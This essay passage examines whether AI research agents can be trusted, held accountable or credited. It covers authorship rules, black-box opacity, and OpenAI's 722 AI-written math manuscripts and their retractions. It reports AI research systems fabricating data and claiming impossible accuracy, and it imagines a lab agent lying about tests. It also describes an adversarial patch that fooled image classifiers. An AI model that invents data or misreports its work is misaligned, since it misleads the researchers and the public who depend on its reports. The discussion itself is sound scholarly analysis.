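The agent has no tool like Lean to check its claims about the valley. To test its idea about the pump, it could have someone replace the brass fittings and see whether the lead disappears. It could also send some samples to another laboratory, or include a few vials of pure water among the samples to see whether the tests show lead in those too. Such checks are slow and cost money, and they can mislead. If it rained the week the fittings were replaced, the lead might have disappeared because of the rain. The agent has to think of such possibilities itself, because it won't get an error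 message.

The mathematical results therefore count heavily against the performance claim where a reliable checker exists. They show that a system can do some of the hardest intellectual work without anyone first establishing that it cares about the answer or has anything to lose. They don't settle the question for research without such a checker, where a good researcher has to keep looking for ways she might be wrong. The older agents did this badly, as the performance claim predicts, but a simple lack of skill would also explain it.

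### Careless or unskilled?

Two students see a white solid dissolve in ammonia, which points to silver, but both report lead. One doesn't know what the result means, while the other knows but is rushing to finish. The same mistake would appear in both traces, although only the second student is careless.

Some of Ríos-García and colleagues' findings suggest that the models lacked skill. They tested the models' knowledge and reasoning in each domain with separate questions and used the results to predict success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that their statistical model explained, while the choice of control software accounted for 1.5%.

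Some agents also started with steps from an earlier successful run copied into their records. On a machine-learning task with a known procedure, one or two good steps were enough to improve the results. When identifying ions, agents improved only if they received nearly all of a successful run. An agent that could do the chemistry but hadn't bothered to start properly should have improved with fewer steps.

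This evidence isn't decisive, because nobody measured caring. A model that made little effort on the tasks might also have made little effort on the separate questions. Caring, at least in the sense of persisting, can also affect skill. For example, a student who badly wants the right answer may look up what ammonia does instead of guessing.

A laboratory could separate the two explanations by asking its agent, in a new conversation, about a result it had ignored. For example, it could ask whether a white solid that dissolved in ammonia is more likely to be a silver compound or a lead compound. If the agent answered "lead", it would need to learn some chemistry. If it answered "silver", it had the knowledge but didn't use it, much like the model in the block-building test that failed to measure again. In that case, the laboratory could try pleading with the agent to make an effort, which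 improved the models' writing in Zhou and Ackerman's competition, or train it to review its evidence before reporting.

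## Can science rely on a contributor that cannot answer for its results?

The council that has to decide about the valley's wells can't repeat the laboratory's tests, and most chemists who read the report won't try. Researchers constantly use results they haven't checked and often couldn't. Science is therefore a good place to examine the trust claim, the view that good performance alone doesn't make a system fit to rely on.

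### Trusting a colleague and relying on a tool

*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) starts from the fact that nobody in a large research team can vouch for the whole result. A geologist who dates mine waste may not know enough statistics to check the analysis that uses her dates, and the statistician can't check the dates. Each needs the other to be honest as well as skilled. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that much of our knowledge rests on this kind of trust, and many philosophers of science now agree.

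Koskinen distinguishes trust from reliance. A climber who relies on a rope may be disappointed if it snaps, but only a person can betray her. Scientists need to trust one another because a colleague could fake data, steal ideas or cut corners. Colleagues also make value judgments for one another, such as how to classify a borderline slide of rat liver. On this view, it makes sense to trust only someone who can take responsibility for such choices. Peer review, training and written records give scientists grounds for this trust, but these safeguards depend on people's honesty too.

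Instruments fit into this picture because somebody takes responsibility for them. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust the people who built it. Koskinen thinks this arrangement fails for many AI systems. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *essentially* opaque to someone if, given the kind of being she is, she could never know everything about it that bears on its results. The biologist could study optics, but nobody, not even the developers, could follow all the calculations a large neural network makes to classify an image. Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the network, so scientists who use it rely on it blindly.

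One of her examples is a small, round, brightly coloured patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed. When they placed a printed copy in a scene and photographed it, image classifiers labelled the photo a toaster, whatever else was in it. It isn't entirely clear why this works. Developers can guard against that patch now that they know about it, but they don't know how many similar weaknesses remain.

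### Can someone vouch for a black box?

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen asks too much in requiring the person who takes responsibility to understand fully how the system works inside. Peters thinks it is enough for that person to be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He compares AI systems with a three-year-old boy. The boy's parents have to answer for the damage he causes, even though they don't fully understand why he does things and his brain is more complex than any existing AI system.

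This shows that people can be accountable for something they don't understand, but not that anyone should believe what it produces. A father may pay for a window his son broke, but that is no reason to believe the son's account of how it happened. Peters's *Living with Uncertainty* quotes a rejoinder in which Koskinen draws a similar distinction. She accepts that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for opaque tools. But she denies that they can take informed responsibility for the results, because they can't explain on request why the tool classified a particular item as it did.

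Peters argues more convincingly that researchers are opaque too, even to themselves. If taking responsibility required full understanding, nobody, including the scientist, could take responsibility for a scientist's conclusions. He describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to plaques in one region, describe her training and cite her record of correct diagnoses. None of this reveals what happened in her brain, and she may have worked out some of her reasons afterwards. Developers can supply similar support for an AI system, including software meant to highlight the parts of the scan that influenced the answer. They can test the highlighting by masking those parts. If the answer stays the same, the highlighting was probably wrong.

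Suppose the laboratory uses a neural network to judge from photographs whether a solid has formed in each vial, and nobody can explain why it classified vial 12 as clear. Koskinen would point out that nobody decided how much cloudiness counts, though somebody should have. But the chemist can filter the contents of 200 vials and weigh what she collects. Suppose she finds solid in 100 vials and none in the rest, and the network had classified 30 of the vials with solid as clear and 5 of those without as cloudy. It therefore misses solids six times as often as it reports ones that aren't there, which is a bad balance when a missed solid may mean lead in drinking water. By adjusting the cut-off until the balance suits the village and publicly explaining why, she can take informed responsibility for a value judgment without understanding the network.

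Her test supports the network only for vials like those 200. If the supplier changes the glass, the network may fail as badly as the classifiers that wrongly detected toasters, possibly without any sign of trouble. A technician would probably notice the new glass, though she might not realise that it mattered. Peters is right that the chemist doesn't need to understand how the network works internally, but she does need an independent way to find out what is in the vial, and she has to keep using it. Koskinen's worry is serious where no such test exists.

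*Of Opaque Oracles* offers the protein-predicting system AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample to Koskinen, arguing that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting someone who understands everything it has learned. In the 2020 CASP contest, entrants predicted protein shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, and many of AlphaFold 2's predictions were about as accurate as the laboratory results. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) counts AlphaFold's predictions as scientific knowledge and gives up the principle that such knowledge can't be strongly opaque. Biologists must still trust the contest's organisers to keep the laboratory results secret from entrants, but the organisers are people who can answer for what they did.

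### Why an AI system can't sign a paper

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, journals had to decide whether a chatbot could be an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires every author to agree to be accountable for the work and to help resolve doubts about its accuracy. In 2023 it added that chatbots should not be authors, because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics gave a similar reason that year, and added that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright because it isn't a legal entity.

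*Nature* and *Science* also refused in 2023 to accept AI systems as authors, and *Nature*'s editors explained that authorship carries accountability for the work. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, told authors not to list AI language tools as co-authors and made each human author fully responsible for a paper's contents, however they were produced. Under these rules, a human must answer for the work even if an AI system did most of it.

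Two cases reported alongside Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* show what this requirement achieves. A psychology journal retracted a paper about AI at work after its only author refused to share the data. Another publisher retracted an editorial because the editors who wrote it couldn't explain its fake references. Both publishers learned something from the authors' failure to answer and could act on it. An AI system might be better at handing over its data, since software can record every step, but it has no career to lose if it refuses.

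A few experiments have used AI systems as authors. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes "Carl", an AI system from the company Autoscience Institute. Reviewers for an AI conference accepted three of Carl's four papers without knowing that Carl was a machine, although people had helped to varying degrees. In October 2025, researchers at Stanford held an online conference, Agents4Science, that required each paper to have an AI system as its first author. A paper can pass review, as three of Carl's did, without anyone finding out whether its author could deal with a complaint about it.

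Undark also describes tests of two other AI research systems by Nihar Shah and colleagues, who added noise to a dataset so that near-perfect accuracy was impossible. For example, if someone flips a random 20% of the labels in a set of yes-or-no questions, even a program that gets every answer right should agree with only about 80% of the labels. One of the systems nevertheless reported 95% and sometimes 100% accuracy. Both apparently made up data at times and then reported using the original dataset. A reviewer who sees only the finished paper could easily miss this, so Shah proposes that journals examine the code and the record of what the system did. This can work even if the system isn't accountable, as long as someone competent reads the record.

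The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarises a 2026 essay in the *Hastings Center Report* about a "responsibility gap" in research. The essay warns that if researchers depend heavily on AI agents, it may be unclear which person must answer for harm caused by mistakes, bias or invented data. It raises this concern especially about medicine. Suppose a hospital changes a dose because of a paper in which an agent invented some of the data. The researcher blames the agent's developer, the developer replies that researchers should supervise the agent, and the journal says it relied on the researcher.

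Under a rule that whoever signs the paper is responsible, the hospital would know whom to blame. But if the researcher signed forty papers that month, she can't have checked them properly, and the patients needed someone who would have caught the error. The essay suggests strict limits on automating some decisions, such as funding awards and approvals for publication, and suggests that institutions may need specialists in validating AI-assisted work. But it warns that automating routine tasks could weaken the training of future scientists. That would make these specialists harder to find, since someone who has never tested a vial by hand may not recognise a suspicious result.

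### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and chosen the results it considered significant. About 42% of the main results came with proof code in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that the unchecked results might contain errors.

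The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus, which invalidated a central argument. The other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements.

Accounts differ on who noticed the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the error in an internal audit. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. Neither mentions the model reporting it.

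According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Dan Roberts, who leads research at OpenAI, publicly confirmed that the company had withdrawn three mathematics manuscripts and promised further corrections. Each manuscript now carries a note explaining the gap in its argument. Critics could also try to penalise the company, as the Association for Human Mathematics did when it urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. So OpenAI could be accountable for the release even though the model couldn't. But a mathematician puzzled by one step of a proof needed someone who understood that step, and the model that wrote it wasn't available to the public.

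The model could probably have done more before publication. In August, OpenAI had released ten results from an internal version of its Astra model, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the model itself wrote a Lean proof of each one. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that none of the ten proofs left a step unproven. If the October model had tried this with the faulty manuscript, Lean would have rejected the invalid step. The model could also have listed which manuscripts depended on which, so that a mistake in one would immediately cast doubt on those that relied on it. This work takes persistence and good records, and a model could do it without feeling embarrassed about the mistake.

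But OpenAI, not the model, decided to publish before this work was finished. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Instead, it left much of the checking to other people. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found that seven were relevant and only one was verified in Lean. Checking all 722 manuscripts at one a day would take a mathematician about three working years.

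Another AI model could read the papers faster, but someone would have to decide whether its assessment was right. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, about one of the prominent results. Its output described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The model may have identified a real error, or it may have failed to follow a correct argument by a stronger model.

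In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, the philosopher Carole Lee (2026) cautions against careless use of AI tools that evaluate research. Scientists have a history of taking signs of credibility out of context and using them for purposes they don't suit. For example, a program that is good at finding missing references might gain a reputation for finding false conclusions.

### When a proof checker can replace trust

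If a proof passes Lean, mathematicians no longer need to trust its author on whether the conclusion follows, because the result of the check doesn't depend on the author's honesty. They could therefore accept Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding how Claude had found it. Koskinen's argument has little force here, because a much simpler program can check the proof even if the model that produced it is opaque.

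People still have to read the statement that the computer checked, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal version accidentally leaves out the requirement that the two numbers be prime. Lean will accept a trivial proof, since 10, for example, is 9 plus 1. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that OpenAI made this easier in August by listing the twelve main formal statements and the assumptions behind each. A mathematician could then check the translation by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

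Lean also can't show who deserves credit for a result. Scientific American reports that experts who studied the August results found that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean can't show how a model reached a result either. OpenAI said that nearly every October manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate its results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that mathematicians still have to judge a result's assumptions and significance.

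A laboratory report leaves much more open than a formal proof.

| Question | Theorem with a complete Lean proof | Report of lead in well 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow? | Lean checks every step | A program can recheck the calculations |
| Are the starting points acceptable? | Mathematicians read the listed assumptions | Someone has to find out whether the sample was clean and came from well 4 |
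| Does the result mean what people think? | Mathematicians read the formal statement | Chemists and the council have to agree how much lead counts |
| Is the account of how it was produced true? | Lean doesn't check this, but the theorem holds anyway | Logs and witnesses can help, and if the account is false the result may be worthless |

The last row matters most, because if the laboratory agent lied about testing the water, the council would learn nothing from its figure for lead. A program that checks whether the reported charges balance could miss the lie, because an agent that invents data can make the charges balance.

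### Making an AI source trustworthy

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose ways to make AI sources of knowledge more trustworthy. They ask for demonstrated competence, claims that others can test, and good intellectual habits, such as being open about uncertainty and looking for contrary evidence. They don't require an AI system to have beliefs or intentions in the human sense. But they think present systems generally pursue accuracy only as a means, for example because training rewarded it, and don't seek the truth independently.

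They also want institutions and technical records to support the agents, much as peer review and professional penalties support human experts. Each agent would have a secure digital credential identifying its owner and version. A record would show where each piece of information came from, and agents would log their exchanges in a form that nobody could alter. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine their logs. There would be public procedures for correcting errors and retracting false outputs.

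Such records would make it harder for the laboratory agent to invent a test, especially if the measuring instrument signed every reading. They wouldn't have revealed that the lead came from the brass fittings on the sampling pump, because every reading would have been authentic. Somebody had to suspect the equipment and take a sample in a different way.

Non-experts may be unable to judge such precautions. *Responsible AI for Research*, by Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor, discusses a suggestion by Federica Russo and colleagues that they can instead ask whether the developers designed the system with care, and whether the institutions behind it have good reasons to want it to be reliable. The council may not understand neural networks, but it can find out whether the mining company is paying for the tests. This is only indirect evidence, since careful people also build faulty systems. It does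 give caring a role in the trust claim, but the people who build, test and pay for the agent are the ones who need to care. If they are careless, an agent with the same score deserves less confidence on the wells that nobody has rechecked.

### Does a discoverer need standing?

Duede and Friedman consider a social objection to AI discoverers, that a finding may count as a discovery only if the finder has the standing to present it to other scientists. Standing might mean a reputation for reliability, the right credentials, or taking part in giving and asking for reasons. On this view, if an AI system has none of these, its human designers made the discovery.

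Duede and Friedman adapt the story of Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at a major hospital in Vienna, to show that standing isn't necessary. In April 1847 about 18% of the mothers in his clinic died, many of them from childbed fever. In May he had doctors and students wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and by June the death rate was about 2%. Many doctors rejected his explanation. Semmelweis still had some standing because of his position, so Duede and Friedman imagine someone entirely outside the scientific community who makes a similar discovery and is ignored. It seems clear that this person has still discovered something.

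The example suggests that discovery doesn't require standing, but it also shows why standing matters. Handwashing could save mothers in other hospitals only if the doctors there believed it worked. Duede and Friedman don't pursue the example further. They grant that most current AI systems lack standing, then ask why scientists should keep withholding it from systems that make important contributions.

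One reason is that standing brings duties as well as recognition. After the sign error came to light, someone had to withdraw three manuscripts, repair others and respond to critics. If a system produced 722 brilliant results and left this work to other people, it would deserve credit for the results but wouldn't yet be doing everything scientists expect of a colleague. If it reliably corrected its own record, the case for withholding standing would be weaker, though journals would still want someone they could hold to account.

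For now, an AI system's results can get attention because of the company that runs it. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, thought some of the October manuscripts were rubbish, and told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. He looked at them because they came from OpenAI. He might ignore a correct proof from an unknown mathematician, but if she attached a complete Lean version, he could read the statement and run the checker without knowing who she was.
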